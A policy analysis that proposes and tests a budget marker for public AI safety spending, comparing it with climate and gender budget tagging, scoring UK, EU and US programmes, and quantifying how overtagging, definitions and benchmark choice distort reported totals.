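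The amendment puts unfavourable spending in 2023 at €19.9 billion, well below Institut Avant-garde's figure, and cites an estimate of €67 billion by Réseau Action Climat, a network of environmental groups. The three figures probably differ because they include different items, and perhaps because some count planned rather than actual spending, so none of them alone proves the others wrong.

An earlier Assemblée nationale amendment called for a full count of unfavourable spending and for figures on its carbon footprint. Carbon figures would help address the limits of a single grade for harm, because they would distinguish a subsidy that causes large emissions from one that causes very few. They would be less useful for the other five environmental aims.

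Changing methods are a common problem. Fipeco, a website on French public finances, notes that countries still often revise their green budgets from year to year and that no independent body certifies them. The French government now makes some of its figures comparable across years. Its bill on the 2025 accounts adjusts earlier years for transfers between budget lines and changes in what those lines cover. On that basis, favourable spending rose from €30.2 billion in 2023 to €34 billion in 2024 and €36.1 billion in 2025. These adjustments address part of the problem, but they don't show whether a new rating is better than the one it replaced.

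Local authorities with more than 3,500 inhabitants have also had to produce their own green budgets since the 2024 budget year, starting with the climate effects of their investments. From 2026 the rule also applies to public agencies with more than €60 million of operating costs, excluding staff. These agencies must rate all their support functions from the first year, along with half of their other spending in 2026, three quarters of it in 2027 and all of it in 2028.

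Counting more public bodies raises the total without any new spending. The government's financing strategy, also on Vie publique, counts €48.9 billion of favourable spending in 2026 by the state and its agencies, about €3 billion more than the Treasury's figure for the state alone.

### Screening out harm or putting a label on it

A measure must pass a "do no significant harm" test before it can get money from the EU's recovery fund. France's green budget labels harmful spending without blocking it.

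Suppose a new railway would cost €100 million and damage a wetland. If EU officials judge the damage significant, the fund should refuse the project. If they judge it minor, the project passes and all €100 million can count towards the climate target, with no deduction for the damage. France could pay for the same railway and label it mixed. The EU rule is stronger when it works because it can stop a harmful project. The French label gives parliament a record of harm that was too minor for the EU rule to block or that the government chose to accept.

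Each approach suits a different kind of budget. A fund that selects new projects can turn some down, but a national budget has to pay for airports that already exist and power stations that people depend on. Neither system subtracts harmful spending from its total. For 2026, France reports €41 billion of favourable spending and €5 billion of unfavourable spending. This is more honest than reporting a net €36 billion, which would assume that a euro for air navigation cancels out a euro for wind power.

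### Would capability spending need its own label?

France is also spending public money on AI through France 2030, a €54 billion national investment plan that had committed €38.6 billion by July 2025. According to the government's strategy document, money the plan can still redirect will go first to AI, quantum technology, space and nuclear power. A separate label for capability spending would show parliament how much of this money paid for more powerful models, which a safety marker alone would not.

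An "unfavourable" label on that spending would be much harder to defend than the French environmental one. France has committed to cutting emissions, so its officials can rate a fuel subsidy against that commitment. Governments that fund AI usually want more capable systems, and a ministry is unlikely to classify its own flagship programme as harmful. AI risk also has no common unit of measurement like the tonne of carbon dioxide.

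People who broadly agree about the dangers could still disagree about a particular grant. Some would argue that any public money that speeds up AI development leaves less time to make it safe. Others would say that companies will build the most powerful models anyway, that a modest public model adds little risk, and that safety researchers need capable systems to study. The cattle payments raised the same counterfactual problem, but there is much less evidence to settle it for AI.

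A label that only described a project's aim, without implying that the aim is bad, would avoid some of this dispute. TrustLLM, the European language model project, would then carry both a safety label and a capability label. The government would still have to decide how to add up such projects. If it followed the French Treasury's treatment of mixed spending, TrustLLM's full €7 million would count toward the headline total for safety, including the money for training the model.

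## A safety marker worked out and tried on public AI programmes

No government, institute or researcher seems to have proposed or run a marker for AI safety spending between 2024 and late 2026. The closest systems either track AI research in general or count safety grants once rather than every year.

The United States tracks spending on AI research across budget lines. Since the 2020 budget request, NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, has reported it in two parts. "Core AI" covers work mainly about AI, and the "AI crosscut" covers the AI part of work in other fields, such as robotics. For the president's 2026 request, NITRD (2026) lists $1,834.0 million for core AI and $988.8 million for the crosscut, about $2.8 billion in total.

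The crosscut seems to rest partly on coefficients. In every year from 2024 to 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF) reports AI as 40 percent of its research on human-computer interaction, 30 percent of its data management research and 20 percent of its research on networked physical systems, even though its budget for each of these fields falls by more than half over the period. Such round, steady shares look like conventions rather than the result of reading each grant.

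One of NITRD's six focus areas for core AI is the security and resilience of AI systems, which includes research on making them easier to interpret and control. NITRD publishes amounts for agencies and research fields but not for focus areas, so there is no total for this work. A total would require agencies to report one more figure, for a category that already has a description.

Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists came closer to a safety marker when they sorted a sample of NSF grants by hand. They gave each AI grant a primary aim and, where it seemed to have several, a secondary or tertiary one, much like a budget marker's scores of 2 and 1. They also suggested that NSF ask every applicant for AI funding how the project contributes to trustworthy AI. The answers could be used to assign marker scores, but the analysts wanted them for choosing projects, not for totalling spending.

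European funding has had similar one-off reviews. The European Research Council's *Frontier research for Artificial Intelligence* covers 1,048 of the council's projects, awarded between 2007 and 2022. Open Future (2025), a think tank, studied the priorities behind EU digital funding and had to scrape the CORDIS website for some of its project data. The European AI & Society Fund's *How Public Money is Shaping the Future Direction of AI* presents a commissioned study of whether the EU's funding matches its commitment to trustworthy AI.

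International comparisons are cruder. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether the government has dedicated funding for AI safety research, recording a yes or no instead of an amount. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) compares the budgets of national safety institutes but acknowledges that they are not directly comparable. Both methods miss safety work that a country funds through ordinary research grants.

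According to Axios (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a 25 percent tax credit for companies that spend more on AI security research than the year before and publish the findings. Tax officials would have to decide which research counts, just as budget officials would with a marker.

### What to take from the existing systems

The systems for climate and gender spending differ on six choices that a safety marker would also have to make.

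| System | Purpose or effect | Who scores | Unit scored | Conversion to money | Link to a spending target | Harmful spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Rio markers | Mainly purpose | Donor, with OECD checks | Project | Each donor chooses | Indirect, through climate finance pledges | No negative score |
| OECD gender marker | Purpose, with minimum criteria | Donor | Project | Full amount | No minimum share | Do-no-harm check, no negative score |
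| EU climate coefficients, 2021–2027 | Mainly effect | Commission and national authorities | Programme or intervention field | 0, 40 or 100% | 30% of the budget | Some funds screen it out; no subtraction |
| EU draft for 2028–2034, climate and environment | Mainly effect | Officials choose a field | Intervention field | Highest of three coefficients | 35% of the budget, without defence and security | No negative coefficient |
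| EU gender scores | Purpose | Commission | Smallest part it can separate | Full amount | No minimum share | No negative score |
| India's gender budget | Share for women and girls | Ministries | Scheme | Amount the ministry reports | No minimum share | Not recorded |
| Austria's gender budgeting | Results | Ministries | Budget chapter | None | Targets for results, not money | Not recorded |
| France's green budget | Effect | Central team | Budget line | Usually the full amount | No minimum share | Own label; no subtraction |

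The draft marker below was constructed for analysis. It follows the OECD in scoring stated purpose, which officials can check in the project file. It sets minimum criteria, as the gender marker does, and scores parts of a programme separately, as the EU does for gender. It also borrows the French idea of recording a second kind of spending, but here the second label identifies capability spending and does not imply that it is harmful.

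The draft has no built-in coefficient or spending target. It also doesn't give whole fields a fixed score, because the EU's fields for AI don't separate safety work from other work.

### The criteria and the scores

An activity qualifies for the draft marker if it meets three criteria:

1. Its documents name a harm that AI systems could cause, or help somebody to cause, and state an aim of reducing that harm.
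2. It includes specific work towards this aim.
3. It has at least one indicator for that work, such as the number of serious faults that testers found and developers fixed.

Officials then choose one of four entries.

| Entry | Test |
|---|---|
| 2, principal | The activity meets the criteria, and the funder would not have paid for it without the safety aim |
| 1, significant | The activity meets the criteria, but the funder would have paid for something similar anyway |
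| 0, not targeted | An official has examined the activity, and it fails a criterion or falls under an exclusion |
| Blank | Nobody has assessed the activity |

The test for a score of 2 covers only funding. The OECD's two current texts differ on whether an activity should score 2 or 1 if the donor would have funded it with a different design. The draft uses 1, because otherwise almost any language model project with a serious testing plan could score 2.

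Four exclusions follow the ones for the Rio markers:

- **A paragraph on responsible AI.** The proposal includes an ethics statement or a promise to follow good practice, but no work that depends on it.
- **Mere legal compliance.** The developers carry out only the tests and paperwork that the law already requires for their product.
- **Ordinary checks on the project's own system.** The team tests its model before release, but nobody else can use the methods or results.
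- **Very small components.** The safety work costs less than 5 percent of the budget.

The 5 percent threshold comes from the French development agency, which uses it for climate projects. It is somewhat arbitrary, but it sets a minimum share, which the gender marker lacks.

The third exclusion is the most debatable, because making one's own model safe does reduce harm. But a public funder usually wants to know what it pays for beyond a product that works properly. The activity can still qualify if the team publishes a new testing method.

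Under these rules TrustLLM, the European language model project, could still score 1, because bias is a named harm and other developers can use the testing platform. An official would have to find a suitable indicator and check that safety work accounts for at least €350,000 of the €7 million. The score also depends on whether bias counts as a safety problem.

### A narrow and a broad version

Researchers and governments disagree about what AI safety covers, so the marker has two versions. The narrow version counts only technical work to make general-purpose AI systems less likely to cause harm. The broad version also counts work towards several related aims.

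| Type of spending | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Testing general-purpose models for dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes |
| Research on understanding and controlling these models | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting models from theft or tampering | Yes | Yes |
| Reducing bias and protecting privacy | No | Yes |
| Making specialised systems safer, such as self-driving cars | No | Yes |
| Research on AI policy and regulation | No | Yes |
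| Defences against attacks that use AI | No | Yes |
| Retraining workers whose jobs AI has changed | No | No |

The narrow version largely matches two international texts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a safe AI system as one "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) covers only technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". It excludes policy research and focuses on general-purpose systems. Its three areas are assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release.

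Comparing the draft with these texts also reveals some difficulties. Song and colleagues describe safe AI as trustworthy, reliable and secure. The glossary of the International AI Safety Report defines reliability as a system consistently performing its intended function. By that standard, a model that makes fewer mistakes in Icelandic is more reliable, even if its mistakes never hurt anyone. The draft therefore requires a named harm, so better accuracy would not qualify on its own, though it could in a system that gives medical advice.

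The boundaries of what counts as AI safety also change. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. If a government had tied its marker to each edition, its safety total could have fallen in 2026 without any cut in spending. A marker needs its own list of eligible work, and officials should recalculate earlier years' totals whenever they change the list.

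The Singapore Consensus has moved in the other direction. Its 2025 edition treated societal resilience, meaning preparing society for AI failures and misuse, as part of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) made it a fourth area because efforts to prevent harm had not stopped misuse from growing. Its examples include faster repair of software vulnerabilities and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Such work counts only under the broad version of the marker, so the narrow version is stricter than the Consensus on this point.

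Neither version counts retraining for workers, although the International AI Safety Report discusses effects on jobs. Officials could link most training schemes to AI in some way, so counting them would probably make the safety total far larger and much less useful.

The broad and narrow versions of the marker would have produced different totals for NSF's grants. According to the Federation of American Scientists, robustness received about 6 percent of the AI money in NSF's computing directorate, while interpretability and fairness received about 2 percent each. Privacy research's share grew from under 1 percent in 2018 to roughly 5 or 6 percent in 2022. That growth would have raised the total by about 5 percentage points under the broad version only.

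### Scoring eight programmes

The table applies the draft to eight programmes from the United Kingdom, the EU and the United States. The capability column rates capability spending on the same scale. Using AI as a tool for another purpose does not count. The scores are illustrations based on public descriptions, and officials with the full files might score the programmes differently.

| Programme | Budget | Safety, narrow | Safety, broad | Capability |
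|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, UK | £60 million a year planned from 2026/27 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| National Cyber Shield and vulnerability centre, UK | £130 million | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, UK | £165 million | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sovereign AI Unit, UK | Up to £500 million | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI Research Resource (public supercomputers), UK | Part of a £2 billion plan | 0 | 0 | 2 |
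| Horizon Europe call on trustworthy AI, data services and strategic autonomy, EU | €221.8 million | Score by topic | Score by topic | Score by topic |
| Safe-Learning Enabled Systems, US | Part of about $20 million a year (older figure) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| National AI Research Institutes, US | $72.3 million requested for 2025 | Score by institute | Score by institute | Score by institute |

The AI Security Institute is the easiest case because it would not exist without its safety aim. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a government directorate that studies the capabilities and impacts of advanced AI and develops ways to reduce the risks. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) notes that such institutes both do their own research and fund outside researchers. A government should therefore count each grant only once, in either the institute's budget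 or the recipient's.

A regular total would also show how the institute's budget changes. In its allocations for 2025/26, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave the institute £66 million. For the following four years, DSIT (2025) planned £60 million a year, or £240 million in all, to maintain current operations. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the government announced another £120 million in October 2026. If all of that falls within the same four years, the planned amount rises by half.

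The two capability programmes belong to the same £2 billion plan as the institute's £240 million, which is 12 percent of the total. The Sovereign AI Unit, which DSIT established in November 2025, can receive up to £500 million, or 25 percent. The AI Research Resource gives researchers access to public computers and is due to grow twentyfold.

The scores for the cyber and biosecurity programmes depend on the version of the marker. Neither programme mainly makes AI systems safer, so both score 0 on the narrow version. On the broad version they could score 1, because they may protect people from attackers who use AI. But Britain would probably want to defend itself against hackers and pathogens even if AI did not exist, so neither can score 2.

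Even a score of 1 for the biosecurity programme is provisional. The government mentions "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats" in its statement, but this does not establish that AI is the reason for the biological work. An official should look for a document that establishes this link. A laboratory that uses AI to detect ordinary disease outbreaks would score 0.

The word "trustworthy" in the description of the Horizon Europe call is not enough to determine the call's score. EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 307m artificial intelligence and related technologies calls* (2026) reports that the same €221.8 million will also fund robotics, quantum technologies, photonics and virtual worlds. Giving the whole call a 1 and using a 40 percent coefficient would add almost €89 million to the safety total, including money for photonics research. Officials should score each topic in the call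 and revise the scores once they know the winning projects.

They should also distinguish projects that study trustworthiness from those that address it only as a general condition of EU funding. HaDEA (2026), the EU agency that manages many digital research projects, presents accountability, transparency and fairness as principles to include by design. A project that only follows these principles would score 0, while one that develops a new way to measure them could score 2 on the broad version.

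In the United States, Safe-Learning Enabled Systems was an NSF programme dedicated to safety research, so a single score works. The National AI Research Institutes cover varied subjects, so each institute needs its own score. According to the Federation of American Scientists, one of seven institutes that were new at the time focused exclusively on trustworthy AI. That institute could score 2 on the broad version of the marker.

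### Work that improves both safety and capability

Some research is hard to score because words such as "robust" describe both safety and capability. The International AI Safety Report defines robustness as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including when somebody tries to make the system cause harm. But NITRD lists efforts to make AI "more efficient and robust" under next-generation research, alongside better planning and reasoning, and has a separate security area for resistance to manipulation and attack. A project to stop a model from giving attackers dangerous information could score 2. Work on image recognition in bad weather would score 0 on the narrow version, but might qualify on the broad version if the images came from a self-driving car.

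Interpretability research raises a similar problem because its purpose varies. Studying a model's inner workings is safety research if the aim is to find out whether the model hides dangerous abilities, but capability research if the aim is to find unused parts of the network and make the model cheaper to run. The federation's example is a study of which features of a résumé make an algorithm rank it higher. The study could count under the broad version of the marker if its documents mention discrimination, but not under the narrow version.

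Evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do, also serve both aims. A test of whether a model can help design a weapon measures a capability, but a safety institute runs it to estimate a risk. NITRD also supports benchmarks "to spur AI development", which are closer to a competition. Officials should classify a test by the decision it informs. It can count as safety spending if it helps a regulator decide whether a model is fit for release, but not if it only shows developers where to improve performance.

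Sometimes safety and capability aims are impossible to separate. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues describe progress on the reliability and security of AI agents as "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and companies are more willing to use them when they are dependable. A grant to stop agents from following hidden malicious instructions would score 2 for safety if the funder's purpose was to prevent attacks. It could also score 1 for capability if the funder hoped more companies would use agents as a result.

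*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) adds that funders should be more reluctant to support research that does harm as well as good. Funders can't use a safety score to estimate that harm, because the score records only a project's aim. The capability label at least identifies the projects that need a closer look, but it would miss a safety project whose published results unexpectedly helped developers build more powerful models.

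Applied research can also look like safety research after the fact. The European Research Council's *ERC report shows frontier AI research can help deliver EU rules* (2026) presents 238 projects using AI in health, with a total budget of €450 million. The council argues that such research can help make medical AI safe and trustworthy. That may be true, but the aim of a project that used AI to predict disease was not necessarily to make AI safer. Some of these projects date from EU research programmes that ended years before the current AI rules. A project should score 0 unless its own documents stated a safety aim, even if regulators later use its results.

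Shared computers are harder still to classify, because people use them for many kinds of research. Researchers could use Isambard-AI, which opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025, both to train a more powerful model and to test it for dangerous abilities. The federation's analysts classified university computing clusters under capabilities. That is reasonable for the purchase, since the funder is buying general research capacity, but it hides any safety work that people later do on the machine.

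A better method would score the machine 0 for safety and report the computing time that safety projects use. If a supercomputer cost £50 million a year and safety projects used 6 percent of its hours, £3 million would count. A government would have to avoid counting the same computing time again in the safety projects' budgets. American agencies already make a similar calculation for AI as a whole, attributing to it $153.1 million, or about 11 percent, of the $1,429.8 million requested for high-capability computing infrastructure and applications in 2026.

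### One British announcement and four safety totals

The British programmes for cyber defence and biosecurity come from an October 2026 package that shows how much the definition matters. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the package three aims: spreading the opportunities of AI, helping British AI companies grow, and protecting the country from threats. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes around £600 million as largely for defence against threats from AI, but its headline calls all of it "security" funding.

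The itemised amounts total £621 million, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Four security programmes account for £415 million of this. They appear to be the AI Security Institute (£120 million), biosecurity (£165 million), the vulnerability centre (£70 million) and the National Cyber Shield (£60 million), since these amounts add up to £415 million. The last two make up the £130 million of cyber funding in Stan's *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (2026). The remaining items include chip design, local partnerships, economic research and a fund for British AI companies, according to EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026).

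| Method | Counted, £ million | Share of itemised package |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow version | 120 | 19% |
| Broad version, with score 1 counted at 40% | 238 | 38% |
| Broad version, with score 1 counted in full | 415 | 67% |
| Everything in the package | 621 | 100% |

The narrow total is less than a fifth of the package, although readers of the headline might expect nearly all of it to be safety money. The arithmetic in all four rows is correct, but each row measures something different, so a government that publishes such a figure should say which version of the marker it used.

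OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered the biosecurity programme up to £200 million in model credits. A marker for public spending should exclude these credits because they come from companies, and their stated value may differ from what they cost the companies to provide.

### How the coefficient changes the result

The middle score can matter even more than the definition. Suppose a government has an invented AI portfolio of €1,000 million, with €20 million at score 2, €300 million at score 1 and the remaining €680 million at score 0. If it counts score 2 in full, the safety total is:

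safety total = €20 million + (coefficient for score 1 × €300 million)

| Coefficient for score 1 | Safety total, € million | Share of portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 2% |
| 40% | 140 | 14% |
| 100% | 320 | 32% |

The government could therefore report 2, 14 or 32 percent of its AI spending as safety spending without changing any grant or score. With the 40 percent weighting, €120 million of the reported €140 million comes from projects the government would probably have funded anyway. If safety work made up only a tenth of those projects' budgets, actual safety spending would be €50 million, or 5 percent of the portfolio.

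The coefficient also makes the total a poor measure of growth in dedicated safety research. If the government doubled the €20 million by moving money from activities scored 0, the share would rise only from 14 to 16 percent. Moving €50 million from activities scored 0 to new mixed projects would raise the share by the same amount, even if those projects spent very little on safety.

The range depends on the mix of scores. If NSF's computing directorate gave 12 percent of its AI money a score of 2 and another 6 percent a score of 1, in line with the Federation of American Scientists' estimates, its reported share would be 12, 14.4 or 18 percent with the same three coefficients. The 14.4 percent is close to the invented portfolio's 14 percent, but NSF's portfolio would contain six times the share of dedicated work.

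For this reason, governments using the draft marker would report the money at each score separately. The invented government would publish €20 million at score 2, €300 million at score 1, and the amount nobody had assessed. Where a project had a separate budget for its safety work, officials could give that budget a score of 2 and score the rest of the project separately.

The capability label would show how much of the money with a safety score also funds capability work. Suppose all €300 million at score 1 for safety also scored 2 for capability, as did €500 million of projects with no safety aim. Capability spending would total €800 million, and about 94 percent of the money with a safety score would also have a capability score. Adding the safety and capability totals would give €1,120 million, more than the whole portfolio, so the government would also have to publish the €300 million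 overlap.

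## How overtagging and self-assessment would distort a safety marker, and what limits them

Under the draft safety marker, the officials who fund an activity would also score it, as they do in most climate and gender systems. Outsiders who check such scores usually find overtagging. CARE's experts rejected about a fifth of the adaptation scores they examined, even though they had fuller project files than the public database contains.

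Self-assessment might do less damage to an AI safety marker because there are fewer projects to check. Portland State University's *How Natural Language Processing Tools Expose Inaccurate Reporting of Climate Change Adaptation* puts the number of aid projects at about 1.5 million, far too many to reassess by hand. A research agency makes far fewer AI grants, and analysts at the Federation of American Scientists sorted 500 of these grants themselves.

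In other ways the problem would be worse. Aid officials can look up likely scores in the OECD's sector table, but nobody has written one for AI. The same department may also fund both safety and capability work. Britain's DSIT funds the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, so it would have a reason to tag some of its capability spending as safety.

### Why a small true share makes errors worse

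Suppose 2 percent of an AI budget is safety work, and officials tag all of it correctly but also wrongly give 5 percent of the rest a score of 2. The error adds 4.9 percent of the budget (0.05 × 98), so the reported share is 6.9 percent, and about 71 percent of the tagged money is not for safety work.

Officials may also miss some safety work. With both kinds of error, the formulas are:

reported share = true share × (1 − share missed) + error rate × (1 − true share)

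wrong share of tagged money = error rate × (1 − true share) / reported share

The table applies them to true shares of 2 percent and 30 percent. The 30 percent figure is closer to the shares governments report for climate.

| True share | Rest wrongly tagged | Safety work missed | Reported share | Tagged money that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 0% | 6.9% | 71% |
| 2% | 5% | 20% | 6.5% | 75% |
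| 30% | 5% | 0% | 33.5% | 10% |
| 30% | 5% | 20% | 27.5% | 13% |

Missed projects and wrong tags roughly offset each other in the total when the true share of spending is 30 percent, but they can't when it is 2 percent. Even if officials missed every safety project, wrong tags alone would bring the reported share to 4.9 percent, more than twice the true share. To keep wrong tags below a tenth of the tagged money, officials could mis-tag only about 0.2 percent of non-safety spending.

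The assumed share of 2 percent is close to the 2.5 percent of AI research money that went to NSF's dedicated programmes, but the share may be higher now. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to sort 55,794 papers from three large AI conferences. It classes 4.2 percent of the papers from 2019–2026 as safety research, and 8.3 percent of those from 2026 alone. If the true share were 8.3 percent and the error rate were still 5 percent, 36 percent of the tagged money would be tagged wrongly.

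An error rate of 5 percent may be too pessimistic. In the aid data from 1995 to 2008, donors put clearly wrong climate marks on only about 0.5 percent of all activities, but they marked so few activities that these errors made up 31 percent of the marks. If a safety marker had a true share of 2 percent and an error rate of 0.5 percent, about a fifth of the tagged money would be tagged wrongly.

Keyword searches can easily mistag 5 percent of irrelevant items. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 conference papers for terms linked to AI safety or AI ethics and found 11,831 matches. They then used a language model to filter the matches, which left 6,442. If the model filtered correctly, the keywords had wrongly matched less than 6 percent of the irrelevant papers, but those papers made up 46 percent of the matches.

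### How a spending target would add to the errors

If a government spent 2 percent of its AI budget on safety and promised to spend a tenth, it would have to multiply its safety spending by five to keep the promise. It could also appear to keep it if officials wrongly tagged one euro in twelve of the rest of the budget as safety. In Australia, the share of projects scored 1 for adaptation rose by 18 percentage points in a single year, which shows that such a shift in tagging is possible.

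The total would also be a poor guide to progress, because an outsider who saw only the totals couldn't tell a rise in safety work from a rise in tagging errors. If the true share doubled from 2 to 4 percent and the error rate stayed at 5 percent, the reported share would rise from 6.9 to 8.8 percent. If the true share stayed at 2 percent and the error rate rose from 5 to 7 percent, the reported share would rise to almost 8.9 percent.

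Climate targets also tempt governments to overtag, but a government with a lot of genuine climate spending has a smaller shortfall to cover. The pressure is still weak for AI safety because no government has a safety target that depends on a marker.

### Applicants who write for the marker

A purpose-based marker is easier to game in AI than in aid, because applicants for research funding write the project document themselves and want the money. In aid, the donor usually writes or commissions it.

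*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. It lists grant applications among the causes, because researchers may describe ordinary capability work in safety terms to please a funder. It also lists companies' public relations and a habit of treating anything from a well-known safety team as safety research. These explanations are plausible, but the paper does not count how many applications were misleading.

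Evidence from other grants suggests that statements of purpose often lack detail. *An LLM Experiment* (2024) describes attempts to classify what NSF grantees wrote about the wider benefits of their projects. Earlier researchers had found some of these statements vague and hard to code because grantees named a potential benefit without explaining how they would achieve it. Human coders disagreed about how to classify them.

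Funders' own guidance can make overtagging easier. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects and focus areas* (2024), written for applicants to a British grants programme, distinguishes work on AI models from work on the systems around them, with AI-generated misinformation as an example. Honest applicants need such guidance to decide whether to apply, but others can copy its wording to make their projects appear to qualify.

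The draft marker's criteria offer some protection against overtagging, since a project needs a stated aim, specific safety work and an indicator. An applicant could still get a project scored 1 by adding a small testing package that costs just over 5 percent of the budget. Some of that testing might be useful, but a government that counts score 1 projects in full would add the whole grant to its safety total.

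### How far people and models agree on what counts

Broad categories caused some of the largest errors in the EU's climate figures, such as the local roads counted under rural services. "AI safety" is at least as hard to define. *How we define AI safety tools*, from ETO, a project that tracks research on emerging technologies, says no authoritative definition exists. ETO's definition includes explainability and bias but leaves out most privacy research, so it matches neither version of the draft marker.

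Changing the definition can change the total more than any scoring error. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and compared the results with Roytburg and Miller's. Of the 1,882 papers in both studies that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety, only 27.3 percent were still safety under Silva's narrower definition. Most of the others moved to reliability research (31.0 percent) or general machine learning (32.1 percent). Some papers moved the other way, but the number of safety papers in the overlap fell by about 64 percent. Agreement between the two studies was much higher for ethics papers, at 81.1 percent.

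With a single written definition, agreement is better but uneven. Researchers often measure it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *From Interpretability to Control*, compared one person's labels for 144 workshop papers with those of two language models. The models matched more than 90 percent of the person's decisions overall. But for "Machine Ethics & Safety" kappa was only 0.53 and 0.51, the lowest of six topics, while for privacy it was 0.88 with both models. Overall agreement can therefore be high even when agreement on safety, the one label a safety marker needs, is weak.

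Roytburg and Miller report a much higher kappa of 0.925 between two people who checked 120 of their language model's decisions. They agreed on 111 of the 120, or 92.5 percent, so the figure seems to be the raw agreement rate, without kappa's correction for chance. It also covers ethics and safety together, so it doesn't measure agreement on the hardest distinction, which is between those two.

Silva's study comes closest to testing a budget marker because it also scores how central the concern is to each paper, with 3 for the main goal, 2 for an equal goal and 1 for a side note. Two language models agreed closely on which papers to keep as ethics or safety research (kappa 0.89). They agreed less on whether the concern was more than a side note (kappa 0.46). They gave the same answer for 85 percent of papers, but most papers passed at that stage, so much of the agreement could have been chance.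 Another measure of agreement, designed for such lopsided cases, gave 0.79.

A similar judgement separates a score of 1 from a score of 0 in a budget marker. These results suggest that officials would find it easier to recognise a grant's subject than to decide how much that subject mattered. However, none of the studies tested officials, and full grant files contain more than titles and abstracts.

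### Safetywashing and the choice of indicator

A marker counts money, so it can't show whether the money made anything safer. India's gender budget has the same limit; for example, many approved crèches weren't fully functional. A result indicator should help, but the usual indicators in AI are benchmarks (standard tests for models), and some of these mostly measure general ability rather than safety.

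Ren and colleagues tested this on chat models. They combined each model's results on 12 ability tests into one capability score, then checked whether the models that ranked high on this score also ranked high on safety benchmarks. They arranged every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. The table gives some of the correlations.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
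|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to bypass its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's view | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

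About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A project that chose TruthfulQA as its indicator could therefore probably meet its target by training a larger model, and the project would look like safety work in both its documents and its results. Carbon indicators have weaknesses too, but a country can't cut its emissions just by building a larger power station of the same kind.

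The correlations don't prove that a particular project was mislabelled, because a team could raise a TruthfulQA score with a new method while keeping the model the same size. The correlations also depend on the metric. For calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy on one common metric and 20.1 percent on another.

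*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models. One benchmark, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Scores that weighted safe and unsafe records equally correlated at 0.71 with a general knowledge test. The share of safe records that a model recognised as safe correlated at only 0.16 with the same test, but that figure had been 0.85 when only nine models were tested. A government that excluded indicators based on results from a few models could easily exclude the wrong ones.

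An indicator can also be easy to game without any gain in capability. On R-Judge's main metric, answering "unsafe" every time scores 0.69, which beats five of the 21 models with valid results. Ren and colleagues make the related point that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety benchmarks should measure a system's potential for harm, so GPT-5 may rank as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help with weapon design and GPT-2 can't. On this view, a safety measure should sometimes correlate strongly with capability, as in the last row of the table. For a safety marker, it seems better to ask whether a project improved safety at a given level of capability than to ban every indicator that correlates with capability.

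### Checks on the scores

A hypothetical portfolio of 10,000 AI grants of equal size makes it easier to compare how much work the safeguards require. As in the second row of the error table, 200 of the grants are for safety work. Officials miss 40 of these and wrongly tag 490 others, so only 160 of the 650 tagged grants are for safety work. If reading one file takes half an hour, reading all 10,000 takes 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three full-time staff.

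**Reporting scores 1 and 2 separately** takes almost no extra work, because officials already have both figures. It would have made the fall in the EU's principal gender spending in 2025 easier to see, since the combined total barely moved. But it can't remove the 490 wrong tags if they all have a score of 2, and ministers can still add the two figures together in a speech.

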